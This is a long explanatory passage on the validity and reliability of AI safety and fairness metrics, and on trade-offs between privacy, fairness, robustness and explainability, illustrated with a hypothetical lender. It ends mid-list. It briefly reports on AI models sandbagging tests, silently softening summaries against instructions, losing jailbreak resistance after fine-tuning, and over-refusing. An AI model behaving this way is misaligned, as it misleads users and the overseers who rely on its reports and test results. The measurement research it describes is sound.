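Predictive validity is probably what the lender cares about most, and it can be much lower than a benchmark's reputation suggests. Alaa and colleagues tested it for MedQA, a popular benchmark built from US medical licensing questions. They matched each question with ten real patient records in which a doctor had settled on the same drug or diagnosis, then ran seven language models on both. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right but only 28% of the real cases. It did almost no better on cases matched to questions it had answered correctly (29%), so success on a question barely predicted success on similar patients. Llama 3 scored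 lower on the exam (54%) but higher on the records (48%). The comparison is harder to interpret because GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and two cases with the same diagnosis may not be very similar. Still, a hospital that chose between these two models by exam score would have picked the one that did worse on the real cases.

Often there are no real outcomes to compare a metric with. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which borrows from economists' surveys of what people would pay for things, recommends testing whether a response moves in the direction theory predicts. For example, people should value a larger good at least as much as a smaller one it contains. Similarly, a severity score for privacy breaches should be at least as high when the assistant leaks two applicants' files as when it leaks only one of them.

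### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*, examined how often benchmark designers provide evidence of validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search. They then used a language model to discard off-topic papers, which left 522. Finally, 29 expert reviewers checked these by hand and kept 445. This review is separate from the survey of 791 measures by Rismani and colleagues, which has the same main title.

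One main reviewer coded each paper, and a second reviewer also coded a random sample of 46. The average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. That is only moderate, so the percentages are rough.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% define what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, meaning the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the papers have a widely agreed definition. Alignment benchmarks often target contested concepts, such as "harmlessness".

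Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offer evidence of validity, and the reviewers counted even fairly weak evidence, such as a designer's suggestion that the new tasks capture users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, so their ecological validity is often doubtful.

Only 16.0% of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These matter even for simple rates. The lender's assistant refused 190 of 200 harmful requests, or 95%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so a rival that refused 186 (93%) may be no worse.

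A valid benchmark can also lose its validity. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid. But models do significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems had leaked into training data. A public list of harmful requests could leak in the same way, and a model might then refuse the listed requests but comply with slightly different ones.

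The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks it covers concern alignment. However, a 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks also found recurring gaps between the behaviour measured and the claims made about risk.

### Does a safety score measure safety or general ability?

Convergent and discriminant validity are the easiest kinds of validity to measure. An evaluator runs many models on many benchmarks and computes a rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks. The correlation is 1 if both benchmarks rank the models in the same order, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. A benchmark should correlate strongly with others of the same aspect and less with those of different aspects.

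In 2024 Ren, Basart and colleagues, in *Safetywashing*, used this method to find out whether safety scores measured anything apart from general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the tests along which the models differ most. If $B$ is the table of rescaled scores and $w$ is the list of weights, the capability score of model $i$ is

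$$\text{capability}_i = (Bw)_i.$$

This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then correlated it with the models' scores on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral wrongs | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
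| BBQ, answer in the passage | answering correctly despite a stereotype | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | preferring stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting prompts that try to defeat safety training | −0.31 |
| BBQ, answer not in the passage | not filling the gap with a stereotype | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could raise its scores on those just by training a larger model and then advertise this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". In BBQ, the questions that can be answered from the passage are meant only for comparison, yet some developers reported results on them as safety results.

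The choice of formula can cause the same problem. The Brier score, which the lender might use to check its classifier's stated risks, splits into two parts when all cases in a bin have the same stated probability:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{o}_b - \bar{c}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bar{o}_b(1-\bar{o}_b)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The refinement part is small when the borrowers in each bin mostly have the same outcome. For the lender's original classifier, the score of 0.17 consists of 0.005 for calibration and 0.165 for refinement, so nearly all of it reflects how well the classifier separates good borrowers from bad. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure of calibration alone. The Brier score is still useful to a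 lender that cares about both parts, but it is poor evidence that one model is better calibrated than another.

A high correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is invalid. More capable models may really hold fewer misconceptions, in which case TruthfulQA measures truthfulness and truthfulness improves with capability. But the correlation undermines any claim that a better score must have come from safety work. A low correlation also proves little about validity, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a benchmark of random noise would have one too.

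### What later studies found

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks in detail. Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked the models similarly. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between benchmarks with the same label were often near zero or negative. A model's good result on one refusal benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of its result on another. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, because a word such as "bias" may cover several different things.

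Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. This is a serious weakness because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

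The fairness test in *DecodingTrust* may give a model a worse score for knowing more about real inequality. The test asks the model to predict from a list of attributes, including race and gender, whether a person earns more than $50,000. It then measures the gap in demographic parity, which may be larger for a model with that knowledge. The results were much better for benchmarks of refusal and over-refusal. Models that scored high on refusal tended to score low on over-refusal, as one would expect if the first benchmark detects too little caution and the second too much.

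How closely two benchmarks correlate can depend more on how they are scored than on their subject. Desai and colleagues ran a regression on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal to see what predicted a high correlation between two of them. Sharing a format (multiple choice, exact match, or a language model as judge) had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a subject. If the lender picks three safety benchmarks that all use a language model as judge, some of their agreement may come from the judging.

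Item response theory, a method from educational testing, uses the answers to single questions instead of total scores. In its simplest form, it gives each model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, so that

$$\Pr[\text{model } j \text{ answers } i \text{ correctly}] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}.$$

Desai and colleagues fitted this to pairs of benchmarks, first with one ability per model and then with a separate ability for each benchmark, and compared how well the two versions predicted held-back answers. Separate abilities improved predictions more for pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label than for same-label pairs of capability benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the theory to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Three factors explained most of the variation between models: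 strictness of refusal, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context. The two studies are compatible, because safety scores may reflect a few real qualities that don't match the benchmarks' labels, although eight benchmarks is a small selection.

Tests of agents also disagree. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks, which test whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, resists instructions hidden in data, and refuses harmful tasks. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, came first on the harmful-task benchmark but last at recognising harmless records as harmless. The harmful-task benchmark scores a failed attempt as safe, so this model's high score may partly reflect an inability to complete the tasks.

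Safety also did not follow capability consistently. General knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when Wang, Han and colleagues extended the comparison to 40 models. The clearest agreement was between the benchmark of harmful tasks and a separate jailbreak test. Their correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, though with 19 models the plausible range runs from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their correlation is evidence of convergent validity for that one behaviour.

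Correlations from a few models can mislead. Across seven models, Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless records and refusing harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The size of models is another complication, because two scores that both rise with size will correlate even if they measure unrelated things. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks with the standard equation from psychology,

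$$x = Lf + e,$$

where $x$ is a model's list of scores, $f$ is its short list of hidden abilities, $L$ records how strongly each ability affects each score, and $e$ is error. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and it tended to rise with model size. Kearns concludes that this factor is largely a stand-in for size and proposes an equation that includes size explicitly. With it, the largest factor's share fell to 41%. However, the share also fell to 41% when Kearns left size out and only replaced straight-line relationships with S-shaped ones, so the correction for size may not deserve the credit. The new equation's advantage in predicting results on unseen tasks was not statistically significant, and none of the 19 tasks concerned safety. Desai and colleagues made no correction for general ability, so it may account for some of their correlations too.

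### Reliability

A metric is reliable if it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed, but a reliable metric may still not measure the aspect it is named after. For example, a program that counts every reply containing "I can't" as a refusal will always score the same reply the same way, but it will also count replies in which the assistant goes on to help with fraud.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes reliability as the stability of scores over time. Part of this is easy to check for a language model, because a tester can ask it the same question hundreds of times. But results should also be stable from one version of the model to the next, as *Validity Without Ground Truth* notes. This affects the lender if it rents its model from a provider that can change the model without notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that item response theory can detect such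 a change, as well as simple cases of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

A metric's formula can also be flawed. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, summarise their studies of fairness metrics for recommender systems, programs that suggest items such as jobs or scientific papers. Researchers have used more than 30 such metrics, and several have basic flaws. Some fail on certain inputs because they divide by zero. This would happen to the lender with equalized odds if its test data contained no defaulters from a small group.

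Some metrics cannot reach the ends of their theoretical range. Suppose a score should run from 0 (fairest) to 1 (least fair) but can only fall between 0.3 and 0.6. A score of 0.5 looks middling, but it is two thirds of the way from the fairest possible score to the least fair. Rampisela and colleagues correct this by rescaling the reachable range to run from 0 to 1, which turns 0.5 into 0.67. They also found metrics that stay close to 0 however unfair the recommendations are, so almost any system looks fair.

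Some metrics largely duplicate each other, so a long list may contain less information than it seems to. However, metrics of fairness between groups could not replace metrics of fairness between individuals, because two groups can receive equal attention on average even if a few members of each get nearly all of it. Rampisela and colleagues advise anyone who designs a metric to establish which inputs break it, its range, which inputs produce the extremes, how sensitive it is, and whether it duplicates an existing metric.

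It also helps to calculate what a useless system would score. The benchmark of agents' records that Wang, Han and colleagues examined uses the F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

In this benchmark, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.69. Five of the 21 models had a lower F1, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.5, no better than chance.

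### Judging without numbers

Some researchers think evaluators rely too much on numbers. Smith argues in *Letting Go of the Numbers* that accuracy and F1 reveal little about whether a system suits the people who use it, and that when users have a problem, numbers usually can't explain it or show how to fix it. Smith would keep numbers for reliability and usage but add qualitative methods. For example, a lender that interviews ten refused applicants might learn that they take "insufficient credit history" as an accusation of dishonesty, which a metric would reveal only if someone had already thought to ask about it.

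The main counterargument is that people neglect what they don't measure. Ren and colleagues observe that popular benchmarks influence where research effort and funding go. Their own study, for example, leaves out transparency for lack of well-established benchmarks. Rampisela and colleagues add that regulation and policy depend partly on quantification. Alaa and colleagues argue that benchmarks will probably remain the easiest way to compare new medical models. Some critics would rather judge these models by their usefulness in the clinic, but that requires a hospital to install the model, which most researchers can't arrange.

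These replies explain why numbers attract attention, but they don't show that the numbers are right. Developers who reported the wrong half of BBQ had a number for bias and still learned little about it. A quality without a metric can also get attention if someone has to assess it before the system is approved. For example, the lender could require a written review of 50 of the assistant's explanations before launch. Human judgment can also be unreliable, as the moderate agreement among the reviewers of the 445 papers shows, so two people should read the same explanations separately and compare their findings.

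## What happens to the other aspects when one is improved?

Even a valid metric measures only its own aspect. If the lender changes how it trains its classifier to protect borrowers' data, the classifier's privacy score should improve, but the change may also make the classifier less accurate for a small group or easier to fool. An *interaction* is a change in one aspect caused by a method for improving another. Interactions can be harmful or helpful, and a metric set that covers only the aspect the developer was working on will miss both kinds.

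### Private training and small groups

Developers train neural networks in many small steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples and computes a *gradient* for each one, which is a list of numbers describing how to change the model so that its error on that example shrinks. It then moves the model along the average gradient. The usual method of differentially private training, DP-SGD, alters this step:

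$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\lambda}{|B|}\Bigl[\sum_{i \in B} \text{clip}_C(g_i) + \sigma C\,\xi\Bigr], \qquad \text{clip}_C(g) = g \cdot \min\Bigl(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g \rVert}\Bigr).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\lambda$ the learning rate, $B$ the batch, $g_i$ the gradient of example $i$, $\xi$ random noise, and $\sigma$ the scale of that noise. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

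Long gradients come from examples that the model gets badly wrong, and these often belong to groups that are rare in the training data. Suppose a batch contains 95 borrowers from group A with gradients of length 1 and 5 from group B with gradients of length 10, and that all the gradients within a group point the same way. Without clipping, the gradients add up to a length of 95 for group A and 50 for group B, so group B contributes about a third of the total. Clipping with $C = 1$ reduces group B's sum to 5 and its share to 5%, so the model learns very little from its mistakes on group B.

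In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) measured how private training affects accuracy on handwritten digits. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits at about 6,000 each. An ordinary model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. A private model with $\varepsilon = 6.23$ recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s. Clipping the gradients alone or adding noise alone lowered accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, so most of the drop came from the combination. A random batch of 256 images held two or three 8s, and after clipping, the noise was about as large as the gradients that remained.

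They found similar losses for darker-skinned faces in a gender classifier and for African-American English in a tweet classifier. In a test on nature photographs, however, the private model did well on reptiles, a fairly rare class, so rarity does not fully explain the losses.

Clipping shortens the overall step and changes its direction. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) identifies the change of direction as the more serious error. This makes sense for the lender's batch, because shorter steps would mainly slow training, while steps that nearly ignore group B lead to a different model.

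Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, give a theoretical account. For a small neural network, they prove an upper bound on each group's error. The part of the bound that comes from privacy is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda \, \gamma \, \mathcal{F}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the group's share of the training data, $\mathcal{F}$ is the strength of its distinguishing features relative to the privacy noise, and $\Lambda$ is smaller for groups that clipping affects more. Halving any of the three doubles this part of the bound. A bound on a two-layer network can't predict the size of the loss in a large one, but it does suggest that people can lose out within a group too. In Xu and Chen's tests, the digits that the private model misread were mostly badly written ones. A group A applicant with an unusual work history might suffer in the same way, and no comparison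 of groups A and B would reveal it.

Private training doesn't always widen the gap. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested it on six datasets, including ones on income, bar exam results and re-arrest, with $\varepsilon = 5$. Overall accuracy fell on all six, and the difference in accuracy between groups grew significantly on four. Developers often reuse the settings of an ordinary model, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. When the researchers chose settings to suit the private model instead, the gap narrowed on three datasets, and on one of these the harm from private training disappeared. They also tested a variant that scales all gradients by the same factor to preserve their direction. It rarely did harm, but it didn't reliably make the models fairer.

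The result also depended on the fairness metric. On the income data, the gap between groups grew in accuracy but not in AUC, which measures how well the model ranks people. On the employment data, the gap grew in AUC but not in accuracy. A lender that used only one of these metrics could have concluded that private training had no effect on fairness. Each retuning trial on the borrowers' data can also reveal a little more about them.

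### Adversarial training and membership inference

The main defence against inputs built to cause errors is adversarial training. At each step, the program searches for the small change to a record that raises the model's error most, and trains on the altered version:

$$x^{\dagger} = \underset{x \text{ within } r \text{ of } x_i}{\arg\max}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y_i),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error. The model must therefore learn the right answer for the record and for everything close to it.

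Suppose one borrower defaulted although everyone with similar finances repaid. Ordinary training may not fit this record. Adversarial training repeatedly presents the hardest variants of it, so the model may learn to predict default in a small region around it. The model probably wouldn't do so if that borrower weren't in the training data, and a membership inference attack tests for this difference.

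*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six common defences. Cresswell reports that all six made membership inference more successful than it was against the same model with no defence. This is consistent evidence that such defences reduce privacy, but it doesn't show how much more of the lender's own borrowers' data would leak.

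Cresswell notes that adversarial training and differential privacy are hard to combine, though combining them is the obvious remedy. Private training is already slow because it needs a separate gradient for every record. The altered copies used in adversarial training add more computation, and the developer has to account for their use when calculating $\varepsilon$.

### Explanations and the training data

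An explanation of a decision also gives an attacker more information than the decision alone. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) analysed how far this helps an attacker infer whether a record was in the training data (membership inference), for explanations that use the model's gradients and for those that, like LIME, use altered copies of the input. Cresswell points out that the simple model LIME fits around an application will differ depending on whether that application was in the training data. An attacker who has a copy of somebody's application could request an explanation and look for signs of this difference.

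Explanations can reveal more than membership. *DeepLeak* (2026) reviews attacks that use them to infer a person's race or gender, reconstruct the input, or copy the model. Some of these attacks use *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a similar case with a different outcome, such as "we would have approved you if your debts were 10% lower". Counterfactual explanations are among the most useful things a refused applicant can hear, but each one also reveals a point near the border between approval and refusal. An attacker who collects enough of these points can approximate the lender's rule.

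Protecting the data makes explanations worse. Cresswell cites a study in which private training severely reduced the fidelity of explanations across many models and kinds of data. The lender could instead add noise to the explanations, but then an applicant who asked twice might get two different reasons for the same refusal.

### Fairness checks and sensitive attributes

To compare approval rates by ethnicity, the lender has to know or estimate each applicant's ethnicity. Once it stores that information, thieves can steal it and employees can misuse it. Training the model better can't remove this risk, because it comes from collecting the data. Finer comparisons require more data about each applicant, and a result for older women from a small minority may describe only three people.

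Correcting an unfair model can also weaken privacy. Cresswell explains that when training gives more weight to a small group, the model tends to memorise that group's records more strongly. Fairness methods can make attacks that take group membership into account more successful. But they can also make standard membership inference attacks less successful, because the model behaves more similarly across populations. So if the lender reran only its standard attack, it would record an improvement in privacy.

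### A survey of ten pairs

Cresswell's survey covers five aspects, with one main technique for each, and reports that in all ten pairs, improving either aspect can harm the other. The table gives one example for each direction. All are from Cresswell except the effect of fairness on explainability, which is from a simulation by Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*.

| Pair | Harm from improving the first | Harm from improving the second |
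|---|---|---|
| Fairness, privacy | the model memorises small groups' records more | clipping lowers accuracy most for under-represented groups |
| Fairness, robustness | records end up closer to the decision boundary, where attacks succeed more easily | adversarial training widens gaps in accuracy between classes |
| Fairness, explainability | a parity penalty makes predictions depend on an irrelevant feature | explanations are less faithful for some groups |
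| Fairness, uncertainty | equal coverage for each group makes prediction sets larger on average | people decide better with small sets, which some groups get less often |
| Privacy, robustness | decision boundaries become less smooth | adversarial training helps membership inference |
| Privacy, explainability | noise lowers the fidelity of explanations | explanations help membership inference |
| Privacy, uncertainty | clipping worsens calibration | prediction sets help membership inference |
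| Robustness, explainability | outside image data, explanations can become less faithful | tiny changes to an input can alter the explanation but not the decision |
| Robustness, uncertainty | prediction sets grow, even for normal inputs | an attacker can break the coverage guarantee |
| Explainability, uncertainty | explaining a doubtful prediction can create false confidence | a set of conflicting answers is harder to explain than one answer |

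In some cells, the harm is that an existing quality gets worse, as when clipping lowers accuracy for group B. In others, the harm comes from a weakness in a newly added component. For example, if the lender adds prediction sets to its classifier, an attacker can interfere with the sets, but the classifier's decisions are no easier to change than before.

The survey also looked for harmful cases on purpose. Cresswell acknowledges that helpful interactions exist and explains the choice as a form of risk management. He argues that harm must be common if he could find it in every direction with only one technique per aspect. But an example in every direction is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose researchers had published ten independent studies on each of the 20 directions, and that each study had only a 30% chance of finding harm. The chance of at least one harmful result in a given direction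 would be

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97,$$

so a reviewer would expect to find an example in about 19 of the 20, even though most studies had found no harm. The survey is good evidence that any of these interactions can happen. It doesn't establish how often they happen or how large they are.

### Does private training make a model easier to fool?

In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) found that slightly altered images of digits fooled an ordinary classifier 19.1% of the time and a private one 95.3% of the time. Cresswell's survey misreports this result in a passage about adversarial robustness, stating that in some cases private training raised the success rate of membership inference attacks from 19% to 95%. That would be very odd, since differential privacy exists to limit such attacks, and a 19% success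 rate would normally be far below chance.

Even with the right label, the comparison is not typical. Boenisch and colleagues chose that private model's settings to demonstrate *gradient masking*, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker but the model is still easy to fool. The attack's success rate against the other private models of the same design that they trained with noise ranged from 21.6% to 98.3%. When they allowed larger changes to the images, the attack fooled the ordinary model 83.2% of the time and the private models with the tightest clipping 71% to 74% of the time.

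Bu and Zhang (2022) found in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* that a private model can be at least as robust as an ordinary one if the developer chooses the right settings. They trained image classifiers with the same privacy guarantee ($\varepsilon = 2$) and varied only the learning rate. In the table, robust accuracy means accuracy under attack.

| Learning rate chosen for | Private: normal accuracy | Private: robust accuracy | Ordinary: normal accuracy | Ordinary: robust accuracy |
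|---|---|---|---|---|
| best robust accuracy | 89.5% | 81.0% | 94.3% | 79.6% |
| best normal accuracy | 92.7% | 27.0% | 94.6% | 55.9% |

A developer who tuned both models for normal accuracy would conclude that privacy halves robustness, while one who tuned both for robustness would conclude that privacy lowers normal accuracy by about five points without reducing robustness. Tuning for normal accuracy is more common, so a lender would probably encounter the version in which privacy halves robustness.

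The attack that produced these numbers uses the model's gradients, so gradient masking can make it fail. Boenisch and colleagues found this problem by using an attack that relies only on the model's decisions. A lender that switches to private training should therefore run both kinds of attack, or it may mistake masked gradients for robustness.

### Language models

Developers often have people compare pairs of answers, then train a language model to be more likely to produce the kind they preferred. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested how such training on general-purpose preference data affects toxicity, stereotype bias, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy. The training did not reliably improve these aspects and often made them worse. One likely reason is that people who compare answers for general quality seldom have to choose based on something like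 a leaked address, so their choices give the model little guidance about privacy.

A more recent concern is that a model trained to be safe or agreeable may depart from the user's instructions without saying so. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes this to alignment training. For example, if the lender asked its assistant to summarise a blunt refusal letter, the assistant might soften the reasons. A safety benchmark would be unlikely to penalise this, but the applicant would receive a false account of the decision.

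Fine-tuning for an ordinary business purpose can also change a model's safety. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) examined fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of parameters. Some of the methods reduced certain biases and increased others. The effects also depended on the base model. With identical settings, Llama 3 8B largely kept its safety behaviour, while Gemma 7B was notably vulnerable. Fine-tuning on programming tasks mostly lowered both safety and fairness. The lender therefore can't assume that results for another company's model or another fine-tuning method apply to its own assistant.

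Cresswell mentions two narrower examples. Fine-tuning a model to behave well on one topic can weaken its resistance to jailbreaks, and training it to make fewer false statements can make it worse at declining to answer when it doesn't know.

Average accuracy can hide the damage in language models too. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained small models to predict the next word in Reddit posts by 80,000 users. The ordinary model was right 18.3% of the time and the private ones just over 18%. But the private models used fewer different words, and they did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. They did much better for users who seemed to have tiny vocabularies, because these people mostly posted emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single easily predicted marker.

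### Improvements that go together

Some changes improve several aspects at once. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on small datasets derived from economic theory, then tested it on benchmarks for factual accuracy, bias (BBQ), resistance to jailbreaks, and over-refusal. The safety and bias results improved substantially, while factual accuracy stayed about the same. The over-refusal result suggests that the model did not resist jailbreaks just by refusing more of everything.

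Demelius and colleagues found that on several datasets, settings that gave higher overall accuracy also gave smaller gaps between groups, so tuning only for accuracy would also have made the model fairer. Cresswell notes that adversarial training often leads image models to rely on features that people find easier to interpret.

Other apparent gains are worthless. Demelius and colleagues cite an earlier finding that very strict privacy can make a model fairer because its output becomes more random. In the extreme case, a classifier that guesses at random between two classes is right about half the time for every group, so its accuracy disparity is close to zero.

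### Are the conflicts unavoidable?

A few conflicts follow from the definitions. Suppose that only one borrower in the training data has a certain rare pattern of income, and that without this record, training would produce a model that handles the pattern correctly 10% of the time. Differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$ allows the record to raise that figure to at most

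$$e^{1} \times 10\% \approx 27\%.$$

No training method can avoid this, because a model that learns much from one person's data also reveals whether that data was used in training. But the limit loosens quickly as the group grows, since $k$ records can change a probability by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With three such borrowers, the factor is about 20 and the limit is above 100%. The definition therefore can't account for the fall to 77% on a digit with 500 training images. That loss came from clipping and noise, which are only one way to provide the guarantee.

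Binkyte and colleagues offer a more general explanation, describing each aspect as a requirement of *invariance*, meaning that a model's behaviour should stay the same when something else changes.

| Aspect | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | a person's protected attribute, such as age | the decision |
| Privacy | whether one person's record is in the training data | the behaviour of the trained model |
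| Robustness | the environment, such as a new hospital or region | the quality of the predictions |
| Explainability | irrelevant details of the input | the prediction, which should still respond to relevant details |

Training a model for accuracy on past data encourages it to use any pattern that predicts the outcome, including patterns that depend on age or exist in only one hospital. Trade-offs arise when developers apply other requirements, such as fairness, to every pattern alike. For example, a penalty for unequal approval rates discourages the model from using anything that differs between groups, even when there is a good reason to use it.

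Their remedy is to draw a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and then decide which routes the model may use. For the lender, ethnicity might be linked to repayment through income and through postcode. If the lender treats income as legitimate and postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, it can block the route through postcode and keep the one through income. This might help privacy too, because a model that ignores postcode gives an attacker less help in guessing a person's postcode.

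Binkyte and colleagues tested these trade-offs on 6,000 simulated patients, with a model that predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affected readmission directly, through laboratory results, which they counted as legitimate, and through insurance type, which they counted as an unfair stand-in for age. Hospitals differed in their policies, which affected readmission, and in measurement artefacts, which didn't. Adding noise to every feature reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer patients' insurance from other data. A penalty for unequal predictions made the model fairer but less accurate, and more reliant on the artefacts.

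A model that used only the laboratory results and the hospital came first on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. Another model, trained with partial causal knowledge and data from extra simulated hospitals, came first on robustness.

The simulation favours the causal model in several ways, most of which Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge. The model had the true graph, whereas the lender would have to guess or estimate one, and a wrong graph can block a legitimate route or leave an unfair one open. Its explainability score was perfect by construction, because the score measures how far a model relies on the features marked as legitimate in the graph. Fairness and privacy both depended on insurance type, so one change was bound to help both. Only the causal model received the hospital's identity directly, so its lead in accuracy is hard to interpret. The privacy test checked whether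 a patient's insurance type could be guessed but did not cover membership inference, where differential privacy might have done better.

Binkyte and colleagues also accept that some tensions will remain. Strong privacy often reduces accuracy, and people may disagree about whether a route is fair even when they agree that it exists. For example, a postcode may reflect local job losses as well as ethnicity, and a graph cannot show whether the lender should count the job losses against an applicant.

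The invariance account explains well why a uniform parity penalty harms other aspects. It explains less about Bu and Zhang's results, where models with the same privacy guarantee had robust accuracies of 81% and 27%. Many of the measured conflicts seem to depend on the method, the settings and the data, so the lender has reason to try other settings before it accepts a loss in one aspect to improve another.

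### Measuring every aspect before and after each change

Because interactions are hard to predict, the metric set needs a valid metric for every aspect that matters in the setting, including those that nobody plans to improve. The lender should record all of them before a change and again afterwards, as Cresswell also advises. Hypothetical results for a switch to private training might look like this:

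| Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference, AUC (0.5 is chance) | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Overall accuracy | 86.4% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy for group A (80% of applicants) | 87% | 86% |
| Accuracy for group B (20% of applicants) | 84% | 76% |
| Accuracy under attack | 75% | 66% |
| Fidelity of explanations | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0.08 |

From the first two rows alone, the lender would see a large gain in privacy and a 2.4-point drop in accuracy. The other rows show that the drop falls mostly on group B and that the classifier has become easier to fool and harder to explain. The lender might still accept the change, but would probably try other settings first.

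A change can also make a metric less valid. Private training can mask the gradients that an attack relies on, and fairness training can make a standard membership inference attack less successful while making a group-aware attack more successful. In both cases, the old metric improves while the system becomes more vulnerable. For each change, the lender should ask how it might make the existing test unreliable and add a second test that doesn't have the same flaw.

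Small differences may be due to chance, but the lender can judge them better by reusing the same test requests and counting those whose result changed. Suppose the assistant refused 190 of 200 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 180 afterwards. If 12 went from refusal to compliance and 2 went the other way, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. Training is also partly random, so if the budget allows, the lender should train each version of the classifier several times and compare the averages.

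The lender should make one change at a time and repeat all the measurements after each. If it adds private training, a fairness penalty and adversarial training together and accuracy for group B falls, it won't know which to adjust. A later change can also undo an earlier one. For example, adversarial training may bring back some of the leakage that a previous fix removed, so the lender has to repeat the privacy test even though the model passed it the month before.

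## Why is there no general procedure for choosing the metrics?

Somebody must choose a metric for each aspect before it can be measured before and after each change. There are five main arguments for why no general rule exists for this choice. Some prove that a certain kind of rule is impossible, while others only point to work that nobody has done yet.

### Some fairness metrics exclude each other

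Suppose the lender refuses every applicant whom its classifier expects to default. Four numbers describe how this works out in a group:

- $p$ is the share of applicants who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refusals that are correct, meaning that the applicant would have defaulted.
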